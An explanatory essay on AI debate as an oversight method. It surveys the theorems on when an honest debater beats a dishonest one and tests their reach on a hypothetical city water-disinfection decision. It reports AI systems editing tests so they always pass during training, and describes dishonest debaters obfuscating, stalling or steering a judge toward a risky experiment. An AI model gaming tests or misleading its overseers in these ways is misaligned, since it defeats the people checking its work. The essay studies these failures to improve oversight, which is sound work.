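# Do the proofs behind AI debate cover questions about real-world consequences?

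## AI debate, its proofs, and questions about consequences

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer or check unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker party, the judge, reads the exchange and decides who won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way to train AI systems. Developers reward each debater for winning, in the hope that telling the truth will be the best way to win. Since then, a small group of computer scientists has proved theorems that state conditions under which an honest debater can beat a dishonest one. In those theorems, a question is a calculation, possibly a long one, made of steps that somebody can check. Much of what people would like to ask a capable AI system is instead about what will happen if they take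 some action.

### How a debate narrows to one claim

In AI debate, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They take turns making brief statements up to an agreed limit. The judge then reads everything and names a winner. Because one side's win is the other's loss, neither gains by letting the other's error pass.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with prime numbers, the whole numbers above 1 that only 1 and themselves divide. A judge can easily test whether one number is prime but cannot count all the primes up to some enormous limit. A small example shows how a debate gets around this. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are seven primes below 16, and the other, Bob, disputes it. There are actually six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Alice must split her total between the numbers below 8 and those from 8 to 15, and she answers four and three. The four is correct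 but the three is not, so Bob points to the upper half. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob points to the second range. She places one prime at 12 or 13 and another at 14 or 15. Bob points to the last pair, and Alice has to pick a number, so she names 15. The judge finds that 15 is divisible by 3, so Bob wins.

Alice could have put the false count in another range, but she could not have avoided one, because two true counts never add up to a false total. Each split halves the range, so four splits narrow 16 numbers to one, and about thirty do the same for a billion. The judge does some addition along the way and tests a single number at the end. The claim about that number decides the dispute and is called the final query. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false count to point to.

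The final query does not have to be arithmetic. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical debate over a large software change. The reviewing debater claims that one function returns a wrong value. The debater who wrote the code traces the function step by step, and the reviewer objects to one step, a call to a shared library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. A human judge can then check the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

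In both examples, Bob has to know at every turn which part contains the error. Irving and colleagues rest the whole approach on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they call an empirical matter for any particular setting. But the claim is provable for prime numbers if Bob can count.

### What a guarantee contains

A guarantee in this field is a theorem about one set of debate rules and one class of questions. It has two parts, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that a debater who defends a true claim can win, whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that an honest opponent can beat a debater who defends a false claim. Neither is useful without the other, because a judge who always sides with the debater defending the claim gives perfect completeness, and a judge who never does gives perfect soundness.

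*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the judge to accept a true claim with a probability of at least *c*, which is above one half, and a false claim with a probability of at most *s*, which is below one half. In its theorem for questions that involve chance, *c* is 3/5 and *s* is 2/5. Repeating the debate makes the verdict more reliable. If each of 101 independent debates has a 3/5 chance of ending correctly, the majority verdict is right about 98% of the time.

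The guarantees also differ in how much computing they allow the parties. Irving and colleagues gave the debaters unlimited computing power, which no real system has, and limited the judge to polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Under those assumptions, debate can settle any problem in a very large class called PSPACE. In the 2023 theorems, the honest debater needs only polynomial time to beat a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power, but the theorems apply only where someone could write out the whole argument in a form that humans could check, given enough patience. The 2025 protocol doesn't require the whole argument to be written out. Its honest debater needs computing effort comparable to its opponent's, even against obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments split up so that neither debater can find the false part.

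That last guarantee holds on average over a collection of questions. Debaters trained under it should be honest on all but a small fraction of them, which gives much more assurance to a developer with a million training questions than to someone with only one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol whose guarantee holds for each individual question, provided that the argument does not collapse when a few of its supporting claims turn out wrong.

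The remaining part is the oracle, a source of answers that a computation can consult but cannot look inside. For Li and colleagues, the oracle is human judgement. In the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, it also includes search results, readings from a camera or sensor, and the output of other software. The version number of the library would be an answer from this kind of oracle. Debate is efficient because the judge seldom has to consult the oracle. In the simplest of the 2023 theorems, the number of consultations stays constant however long the argument grows.

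The oracle also determines what counts as "true" in the theorem. A sound debate gives the answer that somebody would reach by checking every step of the argument against the oracle, so if the oracle is wrong, a sound debate can still give the wrong answer. Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as limited but free of error, and the 2023 paper lists as an open problem the case where the oracle answers some queries incorrectly.

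Wrong verdicts can also do more damage in training than their number suggests. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that must learn what is true from the judge's verdicts alone. It constructs cases in which a learner needs to make only *d* mistakes if every verdict is right, but makes a number of mistakes proportional to *d* times *k* if *k* verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers except for *k* false ones, the number of mistakes needs to grow only slightly faster than *k*. These are worst cases built for a proof, and it is unknown how often real training resembles them.

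### Questions about consequences

A question about consequences is one whose true answer depends on what happens in the world if somebody takes an action, such as "Will this software change cause an outage next month?" The question "How many primes lie below 16?" is not about consequences. Neither is "Which version of the library is in use?", because although it concerns the world, the fact already exists and anybody with access can look it up.

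Debate's inventors had questions about consequences in mind from the start. Irving and colleagues let the debaters argue over a proposed action as well as a question, and their first worked example is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Bob's answer is a forecast, which the judge can accept because the passport office has a long record of delivering on that schedule. The 2023 paper singles out cases in which an AI system proposes a plan and argues at length that carrying it out "will have the desired outcome", calling them arguably the most important for safety. The formal definition behind that remark requires careful human checking of the argument to separate good plans from bad ones. Such checking can separate good mathematical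 proofs from bad ones, but a plan can fail even if the argument for it passes every check a human thinks of.

One reason is that nobody can simulate the world in which the action is taken. Irving and colleagues extend the halving trick from prime numbers to simulations. The debaters disagree about the final state of some process, then about its state halfway through, and keep halving until they disagree about a single step that the judge can compute. But this needs an exact rule for a single step, and nobody has such a rule for a city or an economy. The judge cannot look up the outcome either. Irving and colleagues remark that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. The result of an action is likewise hidden until somebody takes it, and the result of the alternative is never revealed. This problem is more pressing if, as Lechner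 and colleagues expect, the advantage of AI systems over humans lies less in computation than in facts about the world that humans have not learned, because a judge cannot recompute such facts.

Chance adds a further difficulty. The same action in the same place can turn out well in a mild year and badly in a hot one, so the honest answer is often a probability. Irving and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater can exploit this by choosing the random events in a simulation one at a time. Each event is plausible, but together they can produce a wildly improbable result, and a judge who inspects only one step will find nothing wrong.

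Debaters may also disagree about causes. In the prime debate, both sides accept that a total is the sum of its parts. But experts arguing about the effects of an action often dispute which influences matter and how strongly each one acts, so the debaters may have no shared rule for deriving the large claim from the small ones.

### The running question: chlorine or chloramine?

All three difficulties appear in a decision that water utilities face. Utilities add a disinfectant that stays in the water as it travels through the pipes. Many use chlorine. Others use chloramines, which form when chlorine meets ammonia and last longer in the pipes, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *Basic Information about Chloramines and Drinking Water Disinfection*. Chlorine reacts with natural organic matter in the water to form by-products, chiefly trihalomethanes and haloacetic acids,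 which US regulations limit. EPA's *Why are water utilities switching to monochloramine?* (2009) gives those limits as the reason some utilities switched to monochloramine, the form of chloramine they prefer. The concern about switching is that a change in water chemistry can release lead from old pipes and plumbing.

The running question is whether switching an imaginary city's disinfectant from chlorine to chloramine will cut harmful by-products without raising lead at the tap within two years. The city still has some lead pipes. The answer is yes only if both parts hold, so the debater arguing for "no" needs to refute only one.

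Here, "harmful by-products" means the two regulated groups. Without this definition, the "no" side could argue about unregulated by-products instead, because EPA (2009) acknowledged that water treated with monochloramine may contain more of some of them.

A debate on this question would mix several kinds of claim, including claims about what a published study found. The "no" side might cite *Evidence That Monochloramine Disinfectant Could Lead to Elevated Pb Levels* (Switzer et al., 2006), which reports that thin films of lead dissolved almost completely in monochloramine but formed a protective, insoluble coating in chlorine. The judge can open the paper and confirm that it contains this result. It is harder to judge the separate claim that a fresh film of lead behaves like a pipe that has been underground for decades.

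Other claims rest on a laboratory test that someone could repeat. *The Ability of Phosphate To Prevent Lead Release from Pipe Scale* describes experiments in which researchers grew scale, the mineral crust that lines a pipe, inside new lead pipes and then switched the water from chlorine to monochloramine. Without phosphate, a common corrosion inhibitor, lead in the water rose from under 5 to over 150 micrograms per litre. In pipes that received phosphate before and during the switch, it stayed below 10. The "yes" side could use this to argue that the city need only add phosphate, and could offer to repeat the test with the city's own water before the city changes anything.

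EPA's *Simultaneous Compliance Workbook* (2020) explains to utilities the chemical mechanism behind both results. Chlorine is the stronger oxidant, and at high doses it tends to keep the lead in pipe scale in a hard, stable form. Monochloramine is weaker, so under some conditions the scale shifts to a more soluble form and lead passes into the water. A chemist can confirm each step of this process, but whether it happens in this city depends on the kind of scale in its pipes.

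The forecast that lead at this city's taps will or will not rise over the next two years depends on all the other claims, but none of them settles it. EPA notes in the workbook that changes to pipe scale can take months or even years, so low lead levels in the first year prove little. Bacteria that feed on ammonia can make poorly buffered water more corrosive, and they thrive in warm water that sits in the pipes for a long time. EPA's 2009 answers also list the amount of organic matter, rainfall and distance from the treatment plant among the factors that decide whether monochloramine suits a utility. Two engineers could agree on every laboratory finding and still disagree about which of these factors will matter most.

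### Why it matters whether the proofs apply

Debate is one of the main proposals for scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work humans can no longer check directly. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in the social sciences. The agent makes dozens of choices, many of them defensible and some perhaps not, and even an expert would struggle to evaluate the finished product. Weak supervision can also lead to cheating. In software training environments with small flaws, AI systems have often found ways to cheat, such as editing the tests so that they always pass, and in some cases the dishonesty spread to settings unrelated to code.

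The proofs may also come to matter outside the laboratory. Some safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy, now rest on debate, though only under further assumptions about training and deployment, according to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026). A city council that gets advice about its water from an AI system is in much the same position as a developer with a research agent. It has a proposal and reasons it cannot fully check, and it cares mainly about the effects. If a theorem covers the question, the council knows something definite about how far to trust the debate's verdict. Otherwise, the verdict may still be useful, but only a track record could show how useful.

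Finding out which of these is the case starts with writing the question as a computation and determining whether a person's judgment or an event in the world settles the final query. The next step is to check whether anyone can sample the random process involved, how much the answer depends on any one claim, and whether the two sides agree on the causal model, meaning which things influence which. Any remaining forecast is scored when the outcome is known. The last step is to review the results of debate trials and decide what a debated answer may be used for.

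## Write the question as a computation

Debate theorems are about calculations. To find out whether one covers a question, a reader first has to specify the calculation that would answer it, including its starting point, the rule that leads from each step to the next, and any steps where it relies on something outside itself. This takes a minute for the number of primes below 16, but for the city's drinking water it is the hardest part, even before considering chance or disputed causes.

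### Why taking turns adds so much power

Irving and colleagues measure what debate can settle by treating the judge as a polynomial-time program and varying the number of statements the debaters may make. With no statements, the program can settle only what it can calculate unaided. With one statement from Alice, it can settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, which form the class NP. For example, Alice can show that a large sudoku has a solution by supplying the filled-in grid. If Bob may reply, the program can also settle questions of the form "Is there a move to which the opponent has no good answer?"

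With more turns, the question becomes whether there is a statement by Alice such that, for every reply by Bob, there is a further statement by Alice, and so on. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers exactly the class PSPACE, which contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a turn-limited game of Go. Nobody could list all the possible games, but two perfect players can play one of them, and a novice can count the score. The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, because a game between two weak players shows little about who could have forced a win.

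Long calculations fit this pattern because the debaters can halve them, as they halve a simulation. A machine's configuration is everything it holds in memory at one moment. In each round, Alice states the configuration halfway through the disputed stretch, and Bob picks which half to dispute next.

A machine holds a single number. At each step, it halves the number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. If the machine starts with 6, what number does it hold after eight steps? The correct answer is 1, but Alice claims it is 4.

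| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 6 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Alice's statements | 6 | | | | 16 | 4 | 2 | | 4 |

Alice correctly gives 16 for step 4, so her error must lie in the second half, and Bob picks that half. For step 6 she gives 2. The machine does go from 2 to 4 in two steps (2, 1, 4), but it cannot get from 16 to 2 in two steps, so Bob picks steps 4 to 6. Alice then gives 4 for step 5. The move from 4 to 2 is correct, so Bob picks the move from 16 to 4. The judge halves 16 and gets 8 rather than 4, so Bob wins.

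Eight steps took three rounds, and a million steps would take twenty. The number of steps can therefore be exponential in the length of the question while the debate stays short. The limit is memory, because Alice has to write out the contents of memory at each midpoint and the judge has to read them. Bob also has to run the calculation himself, however long it is, to know which half is false.

### When the calculation consults a black box

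The judge could check every step in that example by arithmetic. Most questions people want to ask an AI system include steps that arithmetic can't check, such as judging whether a study is well designed. Theorists model such steps with an oracle machine, an ordinary step-by-step program that can also write a query of limited length and get a yes-or-no answer from an oracle in a single step.

In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat plain-language instructions as the program. Their example is a review of whether caffeine improves learning in college students, with instructions to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and run the statistics. The statistics are ordinary steps, but deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes a query to the oracle, which here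 means human judgement.

Oracles are also why debate needs two debaters. Without an oracle, one would be enough. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single all-powerful prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true answer in PSPACE, as long as the judge can ask unpredictable questions. The judge accepts a true claim with probability above 2/3 and, whatever the prover tries, accepts a false one with probability below 1/3.

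Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, proved that the theorem fails for almost every oracle. An oracle can attach a yes or a no to every string of *n* binary digits, and their argument uses the question of whether the number of yeses is odd. A machine with little memory can answer by going through the strings one at a time, but a polynomial-time judge can look up only a small share of them. If *n* is 20, there are 1,048,576 strings, and a judge who looks up 1,000 sees less than 0.1% of them.

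So there is some string that the judge hardly ever looks up. Changing the oracle's answer for that string alone turns an odd total even, which flips the true answer. A prover who argued convincingly for "odd" can keep making the same statements, and the judge will notice nothing unless he looks up the changed string. If he accepted the claim more than two thirds of the time when it was true, he still accepts it more than one third of the time now that it is false, so no judge can meet the standard in both cases.

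The proof of IP = PSPACE avoids this problem for ordinary calculations by using their algebraic structure. It rewrites the calculation as a polynomial, and the judge tests it at random points, most of which correspond to no step of the original calculation. A single false step would change the polynomial's values almost everywhere. An oracle supplies only a list of answers, without this structure. Fortnow's *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* supports this explanation by showing that the theorem holds again for oracles that also answer queries about such a polynomial. Human judgement provides no such polynomial. A reviewer can say whether either of two studies is flawed, but there is no meaningful question halfway between the two.

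Two debaters can settle the counting question the same way they settled the number of primes. Every round, Alice states whether the count in each half of the remaining strings is odd or even. After twenty rounds one string is left, and the judge looks it up in the oracle. If someone had changed a single answer in the oracle, Bob would lead the judge to it.

Chang and colleagues show that a single prover also fails to prove some claims that a thing occurs nowhere. In the drinking-water example, such a claim would be that no home in the city has lead above a certain level. One adviser cannot prove this to an inspector who has time for only a few visits, but a rival adviser who knows of a home above that level can give the inspector its address.

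However, the rival debater has to know where to look. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give both debaters access to the oracle, arguing that a trained model has already learned a lot about how people judge things. They concede that it may be too generous to assume these systems can predict human judgement very accurately on any query.

### What the theorems cost

The three 2023 theorems below assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same query, which makes it possible to prove that the honest debater always wins. The theorem for questions that involve chance does not make this assumption.

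In the table, *T* is the number of steps in the calculation, *S* is the memory it uses and *l* is the length of a query. O(*T*) means the quantity grows no faster than a fixed multiple of *T*, and O(1) means it stays within a fixed limit.

| Theorem | What the debaters dispute | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Judge's queries to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | A calculation, by halving | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*S* log *T*) | O(1) |
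| 5.3 | A calculation, with cross-examination | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*l* log *T*) | O(1) |
| 7.1 | A proposed solution and the argument for it, with cross-examination | O(*T*) | O(*l* log *T*) | O(1) |

Theorem 5.1 uses the halving protocol. Alice runs the calculation once and keeps a record, so she can look up any midpoint. Bob's total work is also about one run, because the disputed stretch halves each round. The judge reads one configuration per round, which is quick if the machine holds a single number. But in a literature review, a configuration might include notes on every study read so far, and the judge would have to read twenty versions of those notes, which is the kind of work debate is meant to spare the judge.

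Theorem 5.3 removes that burden. Alice writes out the whole transcript, Bob names one place where it goes wrong, and the judge reads only that place and the entries it depends on. In the eight-step example, Alice might write 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 4, 2, 1, 4. Because the list starts correctly and ends incorrectly, at least one move must break the rule. Bob names the fifth move, from 16 to 4, and the judge checks only that one.

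The method relies on cross-examination, in which the judge and the debaters can question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate. A liar has more trouble staying consistent this way, because no copy can adjust its answers to fit what the others have said. A developer can easily set this up with a language model by asking the same model the question with the earlier messages deleted.

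Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate how debate reduces human work with the example of legal contracts, where a misplaced comma has cost companies millions. A human rater would see a small, fixed number of sentences however long the contract was. The researchers count only the human judgements made during training. Once the system is in use, the second debater still looks for flaws, but no human judges the exchange. The user trusts the first debater's output unless the second objects.

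Theorem 7.1 matters most for proposed actions. Alice first produces a witness, which here means a proposed plan and an argument that it is correct. The debate then proceeds as in Theorem 5.3, with the plan as part of the input. In the caffeine example, the AI system now devises the review plan instead of following the researcher's instructions. It justifies the plan step by step and carries it out, and Bob can object to any step of the plan, the justification or the execution.

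The theorem assumes that the honest debater already has a good plan, so it leaves out the work of finding one. A "yes" needs only one plan that passes the check, but a "no" means that no plan does, so Bob has to be able to find a fault in whatever Alice proposes. A "no" therefore describes the arguments available for a plan and doesn't predict that the plan would fail.

### How little the judge has to read

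In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure the judge's effort more strictly, by counting the bits of the debate and its input that he must read. They call the minimum number of bits the question's debate query complexity.

Suppose that a circuit of *s* logic gates, each combining two bits, can compute the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's name, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and three more bits for its output and two inputs. For a circuit of a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits.

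The paper's main theorem applies the same method to the judge. Alice writes out the judge's calculation gate by gate, and Bob looks for an error in it. The judge therefore needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input, to settle any question that an efficient debate can settle. Conversely, an efficient debate can settle any question that needs only that many bits, if the judge may have a short hint that depends only on the input's length. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge has to read at least log₂ *n* bits, and choosing at random which bits to read saves him no more than about three.

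The paper concludes that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however hard the problem. That is closer to a minimum than to a typical number, because the theorem allows any fixed multiple of log *n*. A circuit of a trillion gates would need about 43 bits by the method above. The difference hardly matters in practice, since 43 bits is still very little to read.

The more important assumptions are that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the calculation contains no oracle. It is an open problem how many bits the judge would need to read if the calculation included queries to human judgement. Reading a bit is also much quicker than making a judgement. The judge can read in a moment that Alice marked a study as sound, but an expert might need a day to decide whether it is.

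### What the city's question lacks

Unlike the 2023 theorems, the recursive protocol of 2025 does not require the debaters to write out a full, checkable argument. But it works on a class of questions that Brown-Cohen and colleagues define strictly. Whether the answer is yes or no, there must still be a proof of it that somebody could check with the oracle's help.

Some parts of the running question meet both conditions. One is what Switzer and colleagues reported about lead films, because their paper settles it. Another is whether the city's trihalomethanes exceeded the legal limit last year, because the utility has the test results.

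"Lead at the tap will not rise within two years" satisfies neither. A yes would require a transcript that passes every check if lead will stay low and fails if it won't. The "yes" side can assemble a file of pipe experiments with phosphate, the chemistry of the scale and a dosing schedule, the "no" side can assemble one on dissolving lead films and old pipes, and every step in both could be correct. Both files could exist today, and they would be the same even if the city later had a hot summer, a bloom of ammonia-feeding bacteria and a rise in lead.

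This is the same difficulty as in the counting argument of Chang and colleagues. The outcome at the taps is like the string the judge never looks up. If the outcome were different, the true answer would change, but everything anyone can say in the debate would stay the same. In the counting case, a second debater solved the problem because he knew the oracle's answers. Here neither debater knows the outcome or has a rule for calculating it from present facts, so competition between them cannot reveal it.

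In two years, the utility will have lead samples from before and after the switch. These will serve as a short proof, since the judge will only need to compare them. The theorems will then cover the question. That will be too late for the council's decision, but the samples can still be used to grade the forecast.

### Replacing the outcome with an argument

The usual fix is for the council to ask whether careful reviewers would accept some argument that lead will stay low, rather than whether lead will stay low. More precisely, it might ask, "Is there a plan for switching to chloramine, with an argument of at most 200 pages that by-products will fall and lead will not rise, in which reviewers would accept every step?"

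The question is now a computation with an oracle. The program queries the oracle on whether each step of the argument is clearly correct, given the steps it relies on, and outputs yes if every reply is yes. If the reviewers are consistent, Theorem 7.1 applies directly, with the plan and its argument as the witness. The caffeine example already has this form, since its first instruction is to check that each step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct.

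Debating the new question still helps a council that cannot read 200 pages of water chemistry. Suppose Alice claims, in one of her argument's 2,000 steps, that the laboratory tested pipes dug up from the city's streets. Bob points to that step and produces the laboratory's record, which lists newly bought pipes. The judge reads two lines and rules for Bob. A debater who expects to be caught this way has good reason not to misquote studies, hide bad test results or get the sums wrong.

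The theorem now guarantees that the verdict matches what the reviewers would accept, but no proof about debate addresses how often the arguments they accept turn out to be right about the taps. Omissions are the obvious weak point. Bob wins by showing that a step is wrong, but if the argument never mentions water temperature, there may be no wrong step to show. The council could add a final step stating that the argument leaves out nothing important. But a reviewer would then have to judge the whole subject in one query, which is the kind of task that debate was supposed to break up.

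The meaning of "no" changes as well. On the new question, it means that nobody could make an acceptable case that lead will stay low. A cautious council might treat that as a reason to keep chlorine. But it could also ask whether anyone could make an acceptable case that by-products will stay within the limits without the switch, and the verdict might again be "no". Both verdicts would be correct, and the council would still have to choose whether to switch.

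The 2025 protocol also requires a checkable proof when the answer is "no". Proving that no acceptable argument exists would mean ruling out every argument of up to 200 pages. An acceptable argument for the opposite forecast can't serve as the proof of "no" either, because reviewers might accept arguments for both sides of a disputed question, or for neither, and the definition allows only one answer to have a proof.

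The council can avoid this problem by narrowing the question again: "If the review panel applies this checklist to this file of evidence, will it approve the switch?" The record of the panel's review is a checkable proof of whichever answer it reaches. But the answer now depends on what is in the file. If the file contains no summer water temperatures, the panel could apply the checklist perfectly and still approve a switch that raises lead levels in the first hot year.

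## Decide who answers the final query: a person or the world

Once the council has written its question as a computation, it has to decide what will answer the queries. In the last version of the question, a review panel answers all of them. The 2023 theorems of Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow other sources, including what the paper calls "responses from nature", such as real-world data and observations. The proofs work the same way for all of these sources. But the chosen source, called the oracle, determines what counts as true, so replacing the panel with a laboratory can make a true claim false even if the city's pipes haven't changed.

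### Four sources of an answer

| What answers the query | A final query about the switch | What "correct" means in the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Is a new lead pipe a fair stand-in for the city's old ones? | The answer the reviewer gives |
| An existing record | Does the utility's inventory list a lead pipe at 14 Mill Street? | What the record states |
| An experiment that someone can run now | If chloraminated water runs for 12 weeks through a pipe dug up from Mill Street, does lead stay below 10 micrograms per litre? | The result of the test |
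| The future outcome | Is lead at the city's taps higher two years after the switch than before it? | What the samples show in two years |

The judge can look up a record in a minute, but the inventory may be wrong about the pipe in the ground. If the debate ends with the judge checking the inventory, it establishes only what is recorded there, and someone would have to dig to check the pipe itself.

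An experiment can settle a point that neither debater could have proved by argument. But a 12-week test of one pipe covers only that pipe and those weeks, and a second run may give a different result. Extending the result to the whole city requires a separate claim, which a person usually has to judge.

The future outcome is the only source in the table for which "correct" means what the council cares about, but it is also the only one unavailable before the council has to decide.

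One argument can draw on several of these sources, and small changes in wording determine which one applies. The "yes" side would rather ask reviewers whether new pipes fairly represent old ones, while the "no" side may prefer to dig up an old pipe. So the council should decide in advance which source answers which kind of query.

### How a false claim wins

Suppose new lead pipes are a poor guide to this city's old ones, but every reviewer thinks they are a good one. Alice argues that the switch is safe because phosphate protected new pipes in the laboratory. Bob correctly objects that new pipes are a poor guide to old ones. The judge asks the reviewers, who side with Alice, so she wins.

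This outcome is consistent with the theorem. These reviewers make Alice's claim true relative to the oracle, so completeness guarantees that she can win. If Bob had opened the debate by claiming that the laboratory result does not carry over, soundness guarantees that Alice could have beaten him. The theorem guarantees agreement with the reviewers, even when they are wrong.

This is easiest to see when reviewers disagree. In the caffeine example, Alice might state a probability of 3/4 that a human would call a certain study flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks human reviewers, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 3/4, so she is predicting the result of a poll. If 90% of reviewers would accept new pipes as a stand-in for old ones, the winning answer is 0.9, and a debater who says 0.1 because he has seen the old pipes fail will lose.

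Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, also observe that formal work on debate treats human judgements as "defining what is correct". In their own model, a person questions a single AI system. A claim is true or false whatever the person thinks, and the person can make mistakes. The person checks details one at a time, rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it after enough passes. The guarantee depends on how often a check lets a false claim pass and how often the person carries out a check wrongly, and somebody must supply both numbers.

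If one entry in twenty in the pipe inventory is wrong, a reviewer who compares 59 randomly chosen entries with the pipes in the ground has less than a 5% chance of missing every error. But if she also mistakenly marks one correct entry in a hundred as wrong, she will reject a perfect inventory about 45% of the time. Checking more entries makes her more likely to reject a claim that the inventory is accurate, whether the claim is true or false.

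Someone could estimate both numbers for the inventory, but not for the claim that lead will stay low, because there is no list of checks where a known share would fail if the forecast were wrong.

### Measuring the distance from the truth

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, include the world in their model of debate. The model has a set of possible worlds, each with a probability, and one is drawn at random according to those probabilities. Both debaters see which world was drawn, but the judge does not. The debaters choose answers and argue. The judge then performs one experiment, which narrows down which world is the actual one, and adopts the winning answer. The error of the debate is the distance between that answer and the truth about the world. A debate promotes truth if the error is zero whenever both debaters play optimally, so a debate can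 fail to promote truth even when the judge is completely satisfied.

The results are proved for a simple version of debate called feature debate. A world is a list of features, each a number from 0 to 1, and each argument reveals one feature. A debater gains nothing by lying, because the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can check that feature. The judge starts with the correct probabilities and updates them correctly. Each debater makes *N* arguments and scores by giving an answer closer to the judge's final belief than the opponent's answer is.

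If the true answer depends on at most *N* features, either debater can reveal them all in *N* arguments, and the error is zero. If it depends on *N* + 1 features, the error can be as large as the scale allows. Suppose that lead stays low if and only if the utility doses phosphate, keeps the water's acidity stable and flushes the dead-end pipes where water goes stale. The utility does all three, but the judge starts by giving each a 50% chance. Alice reveals these facts one at a time, while Bob reveals irrelevant ones. After one argument each, the judge is 25% confident that lead will stay low. After two, he is 50% confident, and after three he is certain. If he had started by giving each condition a 1% chance, he would be only 1% confident after two arguments, although the right answer is 100%.

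Bob never says anything false in this example. He gains an advantage because the judge in the model ignores that debaters choose their evidence. A real judge might wonder why Bob never mentions phosphate, and doing so would help, but the model does not assume that judges will.

Kovařík and Carey also show how a debater can stall. For example, Bob might reveal that the city's phosphate supplier failed an inspection, and Alice must spend a turn revealing that the city has since changed suppliers. The two facts cancel out, but Alice has one fewer argument left for the facts that matter. In a worse version, she needs several turns to answer one of Bob's arguments.

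They suggest testing for such failures by running the debate again with the speaking order reversed. If the judge ends at 30% in one order and 70% in the other, the worst-case error is at least 20 percentage points. A small gap doesn't rule out a large error, because both orders could lead to the same wrong answer.

Debate does better when each argument is independent evidence about an unknown fact, such as whether lead will rise. The right answer is then the probability of that fact given everything the debaters could reveal, so nobody needs to see the outcome during the debate. Suppose the judge starts at even odds. Alice has three pieces of evidence that multiply the odds of low lead by 4, 3 and 2, and Bob has three that divide them by 3, 2 and 1.5. Together these give odds of 24 to 9, or 73%. Both debaters do best by presenting their strongest evidence first, so the judge moves to 57%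 after one round, 67% after two and 73% after three. The speaking order makes no difference. The judge can also stop early, because neither debater has any evidence left that is stronger than what they have just shown.

This is the most encouraging result for a forecast, but it requires a judge who knows how much each fact should move the odds, and facts that are independent of each other given the outcome. A hot summer both warms the water and helps bacteria grow in it, so a judge who counted warm water and bacteria separately would count the summer twice.

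The remaining result covers a judge who can take in only a little at a time. Each argument reveals one binary digit of one feature, such as whether the summer water temperature is in the upper or lower half of its range. The next argument about temperature halves the range again. The proof assumes that each feature matters half as much as the one before it, and that the answer varies by at most *L* across all worlds. After each debater has made *N* arguments, the error is at most *L*/2^*k*, where *k* is √*N* rounded down to a whole number. If *L* is 1, sixteen arguments per debater bring the error below 7%, and a hundred bring it to about 0.1%. Other fixed weights give similar results, but somebody has to know the weights, and engineers who disagree about what causes lead release will also disagree about the weights.

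The model can also include dangerous experiments. Kovařík and Carey suggest a version in which an experiment sometimes only yields information and sometimes bypasses the debate, directly setting the debaters' rewards and the size of the error. Switching one district to chloramine for a year would be such an experiment. It would tell the council more than a test on a single pipe, but residents would drink the water, and if lead levels rose, no verdict could undo the harm. The debate influences which experiment the judge runs, so a debater who would gain from a risky trial has a reason to steer the judge towards it.

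### When reviewers share a mistake

The judge in feature debate reasons perfectly. Kovařík and Carey propose modeling a biased judge as one who starts with the wrong probabilities, but leave the analysis to later work. In the example with six pieces of evidence, a judge who initially gives low lead a 10% chance instead of 50% ends at 23% instead of 73%, even though he hears the same evidence and weighs it all correctly.

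Brown-Cohen and colleagues partly address error by allowing randomness in the oracle's answers. Asking more reviewers helps if their mistakes are independent, but not if they all learned the same error from one textbook. The 2023 paper leaves two versions of this problem open. In one, the oracle is wrong on a limited set of queries, which could be the worst possible ones. In the other, the queries it gets wrong are random. Reviewers who share the same training are closer to the first version.

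In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) assume that human answers reward correct claims reliably enough over the queries that people will have to judge. They limit the sketch to questions about AI research and exclude value judgements, partly because they expect less systematic bias within that scope.

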